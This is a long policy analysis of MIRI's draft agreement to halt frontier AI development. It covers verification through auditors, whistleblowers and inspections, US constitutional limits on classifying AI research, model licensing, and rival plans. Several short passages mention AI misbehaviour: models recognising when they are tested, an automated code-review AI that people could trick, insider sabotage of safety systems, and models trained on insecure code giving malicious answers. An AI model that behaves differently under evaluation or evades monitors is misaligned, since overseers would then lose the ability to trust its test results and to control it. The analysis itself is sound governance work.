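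Auditors from the United States and China could work inside selected organisations, such as former AI companies. The American nuclear regulator has stationed full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant since 1978. AI companies would be more exposed to theft than nuclear plants, however, because an auditor could memorise a valuable idea. For organisations that inspectors already know about, Scher favours automated review, in which an AI system reads code and experiment logs and reports only apparent violations to inspectors. Inspectors would have to be sure that all the code reached the AI system and that nobody could trick it, and he thinks both would be difficult.

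### Catching new methods when someone uses them

When inspectors check a training run against the AI Technique Whitelist, they may also discover research done elsewhere. A secret team might find a better method using a few chips, but it would want a large cluster to train a powerful model with it, and the coalition would be monitoring nearly all large clusters. An unfamiliar optimiser in the submitted code would be evidence of Restricted Research. Scher considers this review especially valuable because it could expose such research.

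The check does not cover hidden chips or runs too small to need approval. Better training data is also harder to spot than a new algorithm. Under Article XIII, the coalition's staff could test finished models, and a model that was surprisingly capable for the FLOP used to train it would suggest that its developer had used a banned method. But nobody can predict accurately how capable a model should be, and models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, so a surprising score would justify an investigation but prove little.

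### How many people inspectors would have to watch

Tracking researchers is feasible only if there are few of them. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. They added up the contributors that six developers had listed for one model each, including 1,135 for Google's Gemini 1.5, 470 for OpenAI's GPT-5 and 199 for DeepSeek-V3, and got 2,708. They nearly doubled that total because Anthropic and xAI don't publish enough information for their contributors to be counted, and because other companies may also have the necessary talent.

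They write that a much smaller group, probably in the hundreds, is critical to frontier development. They cite a 2025 interview in which David Luan, head of Amazon's AGI research lab, said he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge computing budget to develop a frontier model. But Luan was talking about people who can run giant projects, which the limits on chips would already prevent. His remark is weak evidence of how many people could invent a better optimiser on eight chips.

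The team also estimates that about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, but does not explain the figure. Some attendees are students or recruiters, and some may be counted more than once.

The team estimates that about a million people work in the chip industry by counting the full workforces of ten companies, including all 263,000 employees of Samsung, few of whom design AI chips. It thinks only a few thousand people may be crucial, and suggests monitoring the companies as a cheaper alternative to monitoring individuals.

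They estimate that millions or tens of millions of people have basic technical knowledge of AI. Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, had 8 million users in April 2025, and about 4.8 million students had taken a popular machine learning course.

Which count matters depends on the violation:

| Violation | People able to commit it | Most useful check |
|---|---|---|
| A state secretly builds a frontier model | Hundreds, or up to about 5,000 | Job records, intelligence, search for chips |
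| A former AI company continues banned research | About 5,000 | Auditors, code review |
| A small team finds a more efficient method | Perhaps 70,000 | Informants, interviews |
| Someone improves a downloaded model with a known method | Millions | Limits on chips |
| A company designs a more efficient AI chip | A few thousand key staff | Monitoring of chip factories |

Interviewing 5,000 people twice a year would take about 40 interviews each working day, and interviewing 70,000 would take 560. Two large governments could manage either workload. Interviewing 8 million people once a year would take 32,000 interviews each working day, so for that group the agreement has to rely on controlling hardware.

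Interviewers would also suspect many innocent people. Suppose 70 of the 70,000 broke the rules, which matches Yudkowsky and Soares's guess of 99.9 percent deterrence. If interviewers suspected 80 percent of the violators and 5 percent of everyone else, they would suspect 56 violators and about 3,500 innocent researchers. Scher includes polygraphs among his 28 possible checks but acknowledges that scientists have not established their reliability. He thinks even weak signals could prompt further investigation, but that would mean investigating many innocent people.

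### Whistleblowers and surprise inspections

Article X relies heavily on whistleblowers. It protects employees, contractors, officials and researchers who in good faith give credible information about a violation, as well as family members and close associates who are at risk. Countries may not punish them, and any confidentiality agreement that forbids such a report is void. Member countries must offer asylum or humanitarian protection to whistleblowers and their families, and arrange safe travel.

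MIRI describes whistleblower protection as easy to introduce because it needs no new technology, but the politics would be harder. China and the United States would each have to let its citizens report state secrets to a body in which its rival has a veto, and then let them leave the country. Article X offers whistleblowers no payment, partly because governments might see it as bribing their citizens to betray them. Scher is more favourable to payment and points to the American financial regulator's programme, which has paid informants over $2 billion since 2010.

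Whistleblowers are most useful against large projects. If each member of a secret team had an independent 5% chance of reporting it in a given year, a team of a hundred would have a 99% chance of being exposed that year, and a team of three would have a 14% chance. The chance would probably be even lower for three friends who chose one another for their shared beliefs.

A member country with credible information about a suspicious site can request a challenge inspection, which the Executive Council must approve unanimously. The host country must then admit inspectors within 24 hours, and officials may meanwhile watch the site and inspect people and vehicles that leave. Both the host and the requesting country must approve the inspectors. Each country can receive at most 20 such inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

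The need for unanimity is a serious flaw, because the United States and China could each block an inspection on its own territory. The team modelled the procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but Scher notes that the convention gives the inspected country no right to refuse. No country has ever used the convention's procedure. Scher suggests that an international judge, appointed with the host country's consent, could approve searches.

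Short-notice inspections also work better for data centres than for research, because a company can't remove a data centre in 24 hours but a researcher can wipe a laptop in minutes. Inspectors could still look for notes and experiment records, which most researchers need to keep.

### Punishing a country that cheats

If one country suspects another of cheating, Article XI gives the accused 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. The Executive Council can then demand more monitoring, require the country to give up AI hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, Article XII allows any member to take "Protective Actions", including cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes. A country can act without the council's approval, though the council reviews the action.

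Banned research can trigger these powers, but the measures named in the article mostly target hardware. Destroying a cluster of chips in an airstrike wouldn't erase a method that several people already know. The realistic penalty for a small team is arrest in the country where its members live, so enforcement depends on that country's government wanting to stop them.

### Small teams on ordinary hardware

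Scher and colleagues concede that some violations could escape all these checks. They expect a determined intelligence agency to notice a large project with many researchers and AI chips. But they write that work on alternatives to today's machine learning "might only involve a few researchers and commonly available hardware".

The problem also affects mainstream AI. Scher cites an earlier study by Barnett, which found that developers had created about half of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. The agreement lets people keep 16 without monitoring. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips as small as those the developers used.

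He is also optimistic that a hidden team would have trouble telling its good ideas from its bad ones, because many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones. That supports the claim that the ban would considerably slow progress on today's kind of AI. It does little to support restricting other approaches to AI, which might need much less computation and are the least likely to be caught by these checks.

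### Surveillance and the American lead

A government could misuse a register of AI researchers, along with the power to question them and monitor their devices. Scher warns that bad actors could use some of his checks for political repression, surveillance or the suppression of legitimate research. He sees little such risk in whistleblower protection but says other measures would need extremely careful safeguards.

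Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule. They argue that without an agreement, a private company would probably build superintelligence with little public oversight, and one to ten people might control it. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear facilities and restricts the publication of nuclear research. To limit abuse, they suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries.

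The comparison with the present course assumes that someone builds a superintelligence that obeys its owners. MIRI's main reason for the agreement is that developers are not on track to do this, and that a superintelligence they can't control would kill everyone, including its owners. The reply should therefore persuade people who expect the owners to keep control and fear who those owners will be. For everyone else, the case for accepting surveillance has to rest on the risk of extinction. The reply also doesn't help people whose government already represses its critics, because the proposed safeguards would give them little protection.

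Another objection is that a halt would give up the American lead in AI. MIRI's team acknowledges this drawback and answers briefly that racing towards superintelligence would be worse. Elsewhere it estimates that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If that is right, the United States would give up a fairly short lead in new models under the agreement. American companies could keep running their existing models, and most AI chips are in American data centres. But China would gain an equal veto over further development. An American official who thinks superintelligence is controllable, and that six months could be decisive, would have good reason to refuse.

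### If AI systems do the research

The checks on people assume that humans do the research. In their 2025 notes on monitoring chips, Scher and colleagues write that existing AIs did not "obviously seem capable enough" to substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running. The agreement therefore lets people keep using existing models, and inspectors mainly have to make sure that nobody trains new ones.

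That was reasonable in August 2025, but negotiators can no longer take it for granted. The leading companies say their models now do a growing share of their AI research, although people still direct it. In June 2026, Scher wrote that AI systems would probably do much, and perhaps all, of the research by the time any agreement took effect. Models could weaken the ban without replacing researchers entirely. If five people with good models can do the work of fifty, a team small enough to avoid informants could make as much progress as a much larger one, and the head-counts would understate what it could do.

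Barnett calls a model "catastrophically dangerous" if it can cause a catastrophe itself, if it can substantially help to develop a model that could, or if someone could modify it to do either. A model able to automate AI research would qualify even if it were otherwise harmless. Once such a model existed, restrictions on human researchers would be far less effective, and governments would have to control how people run models as well as how they train them.

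This is much harder because running a model takes little hardware. According to Barnett, developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. The parameters of the largest openly available models take up about one terabyte. Sixteen H100s have about 1.3 terabytes of memory, so a group of chips just small enough to avoid monitoring could hold one of these models. If that model could do AI research, the limit of sixteen chips would be too high.

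Governments couldn't solve the problem by ordering the company to delete the model either, because ordinary training leaves many copies on many chips. Barnett writes that nobody knows how to prove to a rival that all of them are gone.

A research ban in that world would need different checks. Inspectors could scan what people ask models to do and what the models produce for banned research, but Scher thinks this would give high confidence only if it covered virtually all the relevant chips. They could also require chips to run only approved models. To keep new models from being able to do AI research, he suggests limiting computer code to 5% of their training data and requiring low scores on tests of AI research. Models trained under these limits would probably also be poor programming assistants. Nobody can yet establish the upper limit of what a model can do, so a low score would not prove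 that it was safe. Scher sees an advantage in monitoring AI systems closely, which raises fewer legal and moral objections than monitoring people closely.

The easiest protection is to reach an agreement before anyone trains a catastrophically dangerous model. Barnett rates both the development of such models and continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse. He recommends that governments start now by tracking chips, keeping chip production in a few places and requiring companies to report progress in automating research. None of his recommendations would slow the publication of better algorithms in the meantime, although he thinks any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some research restrictions.

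### More intrusive than nuclear inspection?

In an online debate about banning AI data centres, one participant argued that governments could hold AI back for decades with rules no more invasive than those for nuclear technology. If better algorithms might make home computers dangerous, governments could stop that research, and the authorities would visit anyone who tried to publish a way to double training efficiency. The participant also proposed that AI chips costing more than $1,000 run only approved software, as iPhones and game consoles already do. The participant was about 85% confident that ending large industrial investment would be enough, without pursuing independent researchers.

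Others objected that nuclear rules are much looser about research than this suggests. Scientists have studied using lasers to enrich uranium since the 1970s. One commenter believed that researchers could freely invent and publish new lasers and separation techniques that might make enrichment cheaper, and would attract attention only when they tried to build a working system. Another said that few people want to improve nuclear weapons in their spare time, while many would want to improve AI. The first participant replied that this was partly due to stigma, and that a world willing to sign such an agreement would probably have come to disapprove of AI research too.

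The comparison with nuclear inspections holds up reasonably well for MIRI's rules on chips. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 declared nuclear facilities with cameras, seals and visits, and the coalition would monitor data centres in much the same way. For research, the objectors have the better argument. Nuclear inspectors mainly account for material, while MIRI's agreement would have governments follow the careers of thousands of individuals and let foreign officials question them about their ideas. If models that can do AI research spread before an agreement, inspectors would also have to control what small groups of chips may run, which is even less like nuclear inspection.

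## Classifying AI research under United States law

MIRI's draft agreement leaves each country to write its own laws against banned research. An American law of that kind would have to comply with the First Amendment, which forbids Congress to make laws abridging the freedom of speech. Signing a treaty wouldn't change this, because American courts don't let a treaty override the Constitution.

*Governing AI R&D* (Alex Mark and Aaron Scher, 2025) examines how those courts might respond if the government classified AI research, and compares this with a licensing system for AI models. Mark, a research fellow at the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, did most of the work, and Scher supervised it. Scher also co-wrote MIRI's draft agreement, so he wants governments to restrict research. Mark and Scher call both policies sound, though they say they aren't recommending that governments prioritize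 them. Their sympathy for such policies makes their doubts about classification more persuasive.

MIRI now lists the work as Mark's *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) and calls it a starting point, because the subject is outside its team's expertise. MIRI's summary is more cautious than the September 2025 text, in which Mark and Scher wrote that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights (parameters). In the summary, MIRI doesn't mention weights and says only that algorithms or outputs may have some protection, which would not rule out regulation. It also says that the Constitution significantly limits what the government can do about AI.

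### Secrets on the nuclear model

Mark and Scher examine a scheme in which Congress would let certain agencies classify types of AI research, including work done outside government. Anyone who published classified findings would face penalties like those for publishing other classified information. They model it on the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, which Congress revised in 1954.

The Atomic Energy Act defines Restricted Data as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of the nuclear material they need, and the use of that material to generate energy. Lawyers call such information "born secret" because it is restricted from the moment it exists, without anyone deciding to classify it. This applies even to information from a university or private company, whereas ordinary classification applies only to information that the government owns or controls.

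The Act makes it a crime to pass on Restricted Data with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage. A lesser offence covers people who merely have reason to believe that someone will use the data for either purpose. The lesser offence would matter more for AI, because a professor who posts a paper rarely wants to help a foreign government but knows that foreign governments can read it.

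Physicists kept nuclear research secret before the government required it. Around 1940 Leo Szilard and others withheld papers that might have helped Germany build a bomb. One reported that carbon absorbs few neutrons, which meant that graphite, a form of carbon, would work well in a reactor. German scientists made similar measurements but got them wrong, so they used heavy water, which they could never get enough of. Mark and Scher cite a history of classification that suggests the German programme might have gone quite differently if its scientists had seen the American result.

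This is the paper's best evidence that keeping a single finding secret can hold back a rival, but the effect of the secrecy depended on a German mistake. AI researchers abroad could test a better optimiser themselves, often with only a few chips.

Physical barriers also reinforced secrecy in the nuclear case. Scientists had published the basic physics before the war, but only a government could build the factories to use it. Mark and Scher compare AI chips to bomb material and algorithms to nuclear science, but they admit that the comparison is weak here because computing hardware is much easier to get than enriched uranium. They also cite Jack Teixeira, a National Guardsman whose leaked top-secret documents spread through Discord chat rooms in 2023. If the government can't always keep its own secrets off the internet, it would have more trouble protecting those of thousands of academics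 who have never worked under security rules.

The 1954 revision of the Atomic Energy Act suggests how an AI law could reduce the harm to ordinary research. It let the government share nuclear data with companies so they could build power stations, and let it release data that no longer posed an "undue risk". The Department of Energy keeps a public list of everything it has declassified since 1946. An AI agency could likewise declassify and list methods that turn out to be harmless or that foreign researchers have already published.

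The born-secret rule would be harder to copy for AI research. A physicist usually knows whether she is working on bomb design, but a computer scientist may not know that her method also speeds up the training of language models. Under a born-secret rule, she would be holding a state secret before anyone noticed. Congress could avoid this by making a finding secret only after an official classifies it, but then the official would have to see it before the public does. Mark and Scher don't choose between the two designs.

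### Algorithms, weights and the Bernstein case

In the 1990s the American government treated encryption software as a weapon and required a licence to export it. Daniel Bernstein had written an encryption program called Snuffle as an academic project and wanted to publish it. He argued that the licensing rule kept him from teaching the method, presenting it at conferences or posting it online, and so violated his freedom of speech.

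A federal district court agreed with him in 1996. On appeal, the Ninth Circuit distinguished source code, which people write and read, from object code, which tells a machine what to do. As Mark and Scher read the decision, source code can be protected speech but object code is not. The Supreme Court never heard the case, and other courts don't have to follow the Ninth Circuit's decision. Since then, courts have generally held that software can be partly expression and partly a working tool, and have looked at which part a regulation affects.

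Mark and Scher apply the distinction to AI. Engineers write training algorithms in Python, a programming language other engineers can read, and universities teach many of the same techniques. Researchers use the code to explain their ideas to one another, much as Bernstein did. A model's weights are a huge set of numbers that a computer produces during training. Nobody discusses them one by one, and their purpose is to instruct a machine, so Mark and Scher compare them to object code.

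Critics could argue that a language model's working parts are inseparable from its expression, because its function is to produce language. In *AI and the First Amendment*, a discussion published by the venture capital firm a16z, the appellate lawyers Allon Kedem, Paul Mezzina and William Jay consider whether a developer's design choices could be protected expression. If a court decided that they are, the weights might be protected too, since the developer's choices shape them.

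A scientific paper describes a training method in English and mathematics, and a court wouldn't need the Bernstein decision to recognise that as speech. Mark and Scher say there is broad precedent for protecting academic freedom. Under a research ban, Bernstein would matter mainly for the code that researchers often publish alongside a paper.

Research inside a company might receive less protection, because a court could treat it as commercial speech. The government would then have a stronger case against companies, which can already keep their methods secret, than against professors, who make their careers by publishing.

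Some legal theorists would give science less First Amendment protection. Mark and Scher cite a 1971 article in which Robert Bork argued that the amendment covers only political speech, leaving out scientific, educational, commercial and literary expression. Congress could easily classify AI research if courts took that view, but courts have since protected far more than political speech. Mark and Scher also cite Robert Post, who objects that the Supreme Court has been giving all speech the protection that only public debate deserves. A government lawyer could use his argument to defend narrow controls on technical information.

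### Why classification becomes a prior restraint

A prior restraint is a government order that forbids speech or publication in advance. American courts presume such orders are unconstitutional and have allowed them only in extremely narrow circumstances. Mark and Scher distinguish classic prior restraints, which ban publication outright, from administrative ones, which are licensing rules, and they put research classification in the classic category.

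A classified label doesn't stop a publisher by itself, as the Pentagon Papers case of 1971 showed. The New York Times had obtained a classified Defense Department study of the Vietnam War and begun to publish it. The government had to ask the courts to stop the newspaper, and lost. Under the test that Mark and Scher take from the case, a court can block publication only if it would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the nation or its people. The wording comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined, so a later court could adjust it. But any test the Supreme Court adopted would probably still be strict.

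The government could instead wait for someone to publish and then prosecute. Mark and Scher think this has practical limits. A trial may force prosecutors to reveal more of the secret, so agencies often discipline leakers internally instead of going to court. Prosecutors have rarely brought cases over the release of Restricted Data. In 2008 they charged Ben-Ami Kadish under espionage law with passing documents to Israel, some of them about nuclear weapons, although Mark and Scher think he had plainly broken the Atomic Energy Act as well. Internal discipline would do little to a professor with no security clearance or government job to lose.

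Prosecution also comes too late to protect a training method. It might deter other professors from publishing, but the paper would already be on thousands of computers. Only a court order before publication could keep the method secret, and the Constitution makes that the hardest remedy to get.

The government has won a court order blocking publication of scientific information at least once. In 1979, the magazine The Progressive planned to print an article that supposedly explained how a hydrogen bomb works. A federal judge in Wisconsin blocked the article, reasoning that the First Amendment can't protect information destructive enough to end all future speech. This is the only case in which a court has directly addressed the born-secret rule.

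The 1979 injunction against The Progressive, which blocked an article about the hydrogen bomb, is a weak precedent for AI. No higher court reviewed the decision, because the government dropped the case after another newspaper published a letter containing similar information. Howard Morland, who wrote the magazine's article, later complained that the born-secret doctrine removes free-speech protection from the one area of policy that has ever threatened the nation's survival. The case also concerned a weapon whose destructive power was already known. In September 2025, Mark and Scher wrote that nobody had yet demonstrated comparable destruction by AI, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even existential ones.

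### A professor with a better training method

Suppose a professor finds a way to train language models with 90% less computation and plans to post a paper about it on a public website. The government has classified this kind of research, and two days before she plans to post the paper, it asks a judge to stop her.

This tenfold saving is larger than the one Ho and colleagues attribute to the transformer, and equals about two years of progress at the usual rate of 3× a year. If the government can't meet the test here, it can't do so for almost any other paper on training methods.

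If the harm occurred, it would be irreparable, because a published method cannot be withdrawn. Irreparability is the easiest part of the test for the government to meet.

Directness is much harder to show. The paper would cause harm only if someone else made the method work at full scale, obtained enough chips and data, trained a model with a dangerous ability, and then misused the model or lost control of it. If each of those four steps had a 50% chance of happening, the chance of all four would be about 6%. Someone weighing human extinction would find a 6% risk easily enough to justify silencing one professor, but it is far too low for a judge who needs to find that publication will "surely" cause the damage.

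The government could answer that the hydrogen bomb article, too, could cause harm only if someone else acted. No reader could have built the bomb at home, and a hostile state would have needed uranium, factories and years of work. The Wisconsin judge stopped the article anyway, apparently because the possible harm was so great. A judge who followed him could give less weight to the intervening steps in the professor's case. But the Wisconsin judge knew that a hydrogen bomb could be built, while here the government would also have to prove that the resulting AI could do what it feared.

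Immediacy causes a similar problem. A training run takes weeks or months, and developers usually need time to adopt a new idea. The transformer paper was about translation, so an official who asked a judge to suppress it in 2017 would have had to predict ChatGPT. Developers would adopt such an idea faster now, but a judge would want evidence of how fast.

The government's best chance is a method that would let people it can't monitor create a known danger. Suppose official tests had shown that a model trained with 10²⁴ FLOP could guide an amateur through making a deadly virus. Sixteen advanced chips, the number that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, would need about two years for that training run. The professor's method would cut the time to 72 days. A government lawyer could then name the dangerous ability, the hardware required and the date by which a small group might have that ability.

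If the dangerous model had taken 10²⁶ FLOP to train, the same method would cut the time on sixteen chips from about 200 years to 20. The paper would still help a large company or a state, but it would no longer let a small group train such a model. The professor's rights might therefore depend on test results for someone else's model, results she has probably never seen and the government might also want to keep secret.

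A judge would also consider each paper by itself, which helps researchers whose methods save less computing power. The government would lose the case against each small improvement because none would cause immediate and irreparable harm by itself, but the improvements would together keep weakening a cap on computing power.

Mark and Scher advise legislators to avoid blanket research bans and to classify only findings that pose a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That is sensible legal advice, but a law that followed it would probably cover a handful of papers a year, if any. MIRI wants to slow the steady improvement of methods for decades, and classification narrow enough to be constitutional would leave most of that improvement public.

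Even if the government won a court order blocking a professor in the United States from publishing a paper, a co-author in Toronto could still post it. The government would also have to know about the paper before its release. In Bernstein's case, a rule already required him to apply for a licence. Without a duty to submit papers for review, officials would usually learn about a method when everyone else did. Such a duty would require every researcher in the field to get permission to publish, and courts would treat the whole system as a restraint on speech.

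### Why licensing models is easier to defend

Mark and Scher think the government could more easily require approval before a developer trains a model, publishes its weights or sells access to it. They compare this to how American agencies approve aircraft designs, new drugs and nuclear reactors. A developer would have to show that the model is safe, and could release it once the agency agreed.

A licensing rule for speech can be constitutional if the agency has clear standards and decides promptly, a developer who is refused a license can go to court, and the government bears the burden of justifying the refusal. Courts don't require these safeguards if the rule applies regardless of what the speech says and limits only its time, place or manner.

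The main dispute would be whether safety tests restrict the content of a model's output. Courts treat a law as content-based if it singles out a subject or a point of view. Such a law survives only if it is narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest, a standard known as strict scrutiny. A content-neutral law has to pass only intermediate scrutiny, which requires it to be substantially related to an important interest. Courts have accepted road safety and energy conservation as important interests, so preventing an AI catastrophe should qualify.

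A test of whether a model will explain how to make a biological weapon looks content-based, because an examiner has to read the answer. Mark and Scher argue that its aim is to prevent dangerous conduct, and contrast it with the refusal of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 to discuss the Tiananmen Square protests. They acknowledge that the boundary between the two cases is blurred, and that training a model to pass a safety test can have unintended effects on its other answers. In one experiment they cite, models trained to write insecure computer code sometimes gave malicious answers in unrelated conversations.

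If a court did apply strict scrutiny, Mark and Scher would rely on Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project, a 2010 Supreme Court case. An American group wanted to teach law and peaceful conflict resolution to two organisations the government had designated as terrorist. The Court accepted that the ban on this teaching restricted speech, but upheld it without requiring proof that either organisation was about to attack the United States. Mark and Scher conclude that the government can restrict models to prevent future harm, but probably can't forbid publication outright for the same reason. They expect courts to find the comparison more convincing for biological weapons than for the risk that people lose control of an AI system.

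The comparison with Holder is less helpful than they suggest. The group in Holder planned to work directly with named organisations, and the Court left people free to speak independently on the same subjects. A developer who puts a model's weights on a public website isn't working with any particular terrorist. That difference would also protect the professor, whose paper is addressed to everyone.

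Supporters of restrictions have stronger precedents in more ordinary cases. Courts have allowed the government to restrict the export of software that simulates nuclear reactions, the sale of programs that give stock-trading advice, and the distribution of computer files for making untraceable guns. The courts disagreed about whether the software was speech but agreed that the government could regulate what it does. That reasoning applies fairly well to a finished model but poorly to a paper about training methods, which does nothing until someone acts on it.

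| | Classifying research | Licensing models |
|---|---|---|
| What the government restricts | Publishing a finding | Training a model, releasing its weights or selling access |
| Likely legal category | Classic prior restraint | Administrative prior restraint |
| What the government must show | Direct, immediate and irreparable harm | An important or compelling interest, and a law that fits it |
| Is future harm enough? | Probably not | Possibly |
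| Effect on algorithmic progress | Slows its spread, if people obey | Little, since methods stay public |

Opponents of licensing dispute that it is the milder tool. The Advocates, a libertarian campaign group, objects in *Freedom First* that a government body would have to approve AI development before the public could benefit from it, and calls this a prior restraint. The group would rely on existing laws against fraud, defamation and discrimination, under which victims can act after the harm. That approach works for a biased hiring program, but it doesn't address Mark and Scher's concern about a system that might leave nobody able to sue.

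Scholars also disagree about whether a model's output is speech. Peter Salib argues that it isn't. Eugene Volokh emphasises that the First Amendment protects listeners as well as speakers, and notes that the Supreme Court has applied it even to foreign propaganda for this reason. Mark and Scher argue that the output counts as the speech of the person who uses the model, but that the model has no rights of its own. The listener's right would also support the professor, because other scientists could argue that a ban on her paper violates their right to read it.

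A licensing agency would also have to treat developers fairly. Mark and Scher recommend that the law state exactly when a company acquires a legal interest in its model, and that licences expire unless the holder renews them. The company could not then claim a permanent right to operate. The agency would normally have to hold a hearing before revoking a licence, as the Supreme Court decided in 1971 for drivers in Georgia who lost their licences after accidents. In emergencies, courts have allowed officials to act before a hearing, for example to seize diseased food.

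Licensing can also hinder research. NTIA's *Policy Approaches*, from the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications, considers limits on publishing model weights. These limits could make it harder for hostile states and other groups to build dangerous systems, but NTIA warns that they could also slow AI safety work by keeping outside researchers from examining models.

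Licensing does little to keep computing limits effective, which is a problem for supporters of a research ban. The professor could still publish her method under a licensing system. Every developer could then get ten times as much from each FLOP, and the agency would have to find and test models from many more developers.

### What Congress would have to do

No agency has the power to run a licensing or classification system for AI. The Supreme Court held in West Virginia v. EPA (2022) that an agency needs clear authorisation from Congress before it decides a question of great economic or political importance. In Loper Bright v. Raimondo (2024), it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Private investors put more than $100 billion into AI in 2024, so Mark and Scher have no doubt that courts would consider AI licensing a major question. They think classification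 would need the same explicit authority.

A president couldn't safely rely on existing powers to restrict AI research. The National Institute of Standards and Technology can write technical standards but can't enforce them. President Biden's 2023 order relied on the Defense Production Act, which lets a president secure supplies for national defence. Mark and Scher argue that a law for obtaining scarce goods is a poor basis for stopping people from releasing weights or publishing research. Nobody challenged Biden's order in court before Trump revoked it, but it mainly required companies to report information, which is much less restrictive than a ban.

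Congress would also have to let the agency move faster than usual. For a significant new rule, White House review can take up to 90 days, public comment 30 to 60 days, and a final review up to 90 more. Together these can take 240 days, not counting the time officials need to write the rule and answer comments. In 240 days, methods would become about twice as efficient if they improved 3× a year, and about six times as efficient at 16× a year, the rate for catching up with an existing model.

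The agency would need separate approval to ask ten or more companies or people for the same information. Mark and Scher estimate that this would take up to 208 days, although the steps they list add up to 268. They want Congress to exempt both systems from these procedures. Agencies can already skip public comment for military matters or for good cause, and a 2012 government survey found that they had issued about a third of their rules without it. But a court blocked the federal Covid-19 mask mandate on public transport partly because it thought officials had misused the good-cause exception.

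Skipping public comment would save time, but it has a particular drawback for classification, because researchers would use the comments to tell an agency that its definition covers harmless work. An agency that skipped this step and kept its reasons secret would make more mistakes, and judges who already presume that the scheme is unconstitutional could cite them.

If Congress banned the publication of training methods, it would also be acting against the administration's stated policy. The White House's *2025 AI Action Plan* says that the decision to release an open or closed model is "fundamentally up to the developer". It calls for government support of open models, partly because they could become global standards and because academic researchers depend on them. Such a ban would go further than limits on releasing models, which the plan declines to impose.

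## Plans to slow AI without banning algorithm research

Four other plans for slowing or supervising AI would let a professor publish a way to train models with 90% less computation. The physicist Anthony Aguirre would cap computation and make developers pay for the harm their systems cause. Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would regulate the few companies that spend the most on AI. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, would set thresholds for risky research done by AI systems. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit known for its forecasts, would have the United States and China slow AI research together and make almost all of it public.

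These plans avoid most of the First Amendment problems that a ban on publishing would cause, but they need another way to deal with published methods that anyone can read and use.

### Aguirre's caps and liability

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) argues that governments should stop companies from building AI that is highly autonomous, highly general and highly intelligent all at once. He calls this artificial general intelligence (AGI) and thinks it would replace people instead of serving them. Companies could still build what he calls "Tool AI", such as a strong drug-design system that can't pursue goals by itself.

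The chapter *How to not build AGI* proposes that developers report the computation behind any model above 10²⁵ FLOP, or above 10¹⁸ operations a second when it runs. It also proposes hard limits, starting at 10²⁷ FLOP for all the computation that goes into a model's output and 10²⁰ operations a second for its speed.

Aguirre's first limit, 10²⁷ FLOP, is a thousand times MIRI's cap of 10²⁴. If training methods became 3× more efficient each year, developers who obeyed MIRI's cap would need a little over six years before they could train models as capable as those Aguirre would allow today. At 16× a year, they would need two and a half years. Aguirre wants the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, and relies on liability and licensing to deal with dangerous systems that fall below them.

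Only a few companies make advanced chips, and they could build the limits into the hardware. A chip could be designed to connect only to chips on an approved list, which would limit the size of a cluster. It could also stop working after a set number of operations until a regulator renewed its licence. These controls would apply no matter how good an algorithm is.

Aguirre concedes that better algorithms may eventually require lower caps on computation, or may make the amount of computation "largely irrelevant", in which case governments would have to regulate AI by its risks or abilities. He expects the caps to become harder to maintain over the next decade as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper, and values them mainly for the time and control they would give people in the meantime.

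The cap on speed matters for research done by AI systems because it limits how many copies of a model can work together, but it starts very high. A model that uses a trillion parameters for each token needs about 2 × 10¹² operations per token, so at 10²⁰ operations a second it could in theory produce 50 million tokens a second. That is enough for a million copies each writing 50 tokens a second, perhaps ten times as fast as people read. Real chips would reach only part of this speed. But if one copy could do useful AI research, the cap would still allow a very large number of copies to do it at once, and a method that halved the operations per token would double that number.

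Better algorithms do less to weaken Aguirre's liability rules, because the penalties don't depend on how many FLOP a developer used. A developer whose system combined all three dangerous properties would have to pay for any harm, even without proof of carelessness, and each company involved could owe the full amount. In some cases executives could face criminal charges, and a judge could order a company to stop training.

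Aguirre would exempt developers from strict liability if they could show that a system was small in computation, weak, narrow or passive. As methods improve, a system could use little computation and still be dangerous, so regulators would have to keep lowering the computation limit or stop using it. Liability also deters only people with something to lose. A company worth hundreds of billions of dollars would take it seriously, but five people using a published method on rented chips might not, and after a large enough catastrophe no courts would be left to hear a lawsuit. Aguirre writes that liability isn't ultimately the right way to prevent large-scale risks, and he wants a licensing agency to take over.

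He comes closest to restricting research in a footnote, where he says it would be wise to forbid intrinsically dangerous development, including systems that can autonomously improve themselves. This resembles ControlAI's proposed ban on AIs improving AIs. He gives no more detail on where the line would fall.

### Regulating companies instead of models

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) starts from the failure of computing thresholds. In September 2024, shortly before California's governor vetoed SB 1047, OpenAI released o1, a model that improves its answers by using more computation on each question. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many leading models at mathematics and coding. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the bill's threshold of 10²⁶ operations would almost certainly have missed o1-mini.

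Automated research makes such thresholds even harder to write. A company could use a regulated model to find a more efficient design, then use that design to train a new model below the threshold. Lawmakers would have to decide whether the law should cover the new model because a covered model helped invent it. If so, they would also have to decide whether it should cover models that the new one helps invent, and how to treat designs that people and AI systems worked out together.

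Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead regulate any company whose yearly spending on AI research, or on computation, passes a certain amount. Only five to ten firms in the United States build the most advanced systems. The law would cover each regulated company's conduct as a whole, including how it handles "novel algorithmic secrets" and whether it watches for insiders who might sabotage its safety systems.

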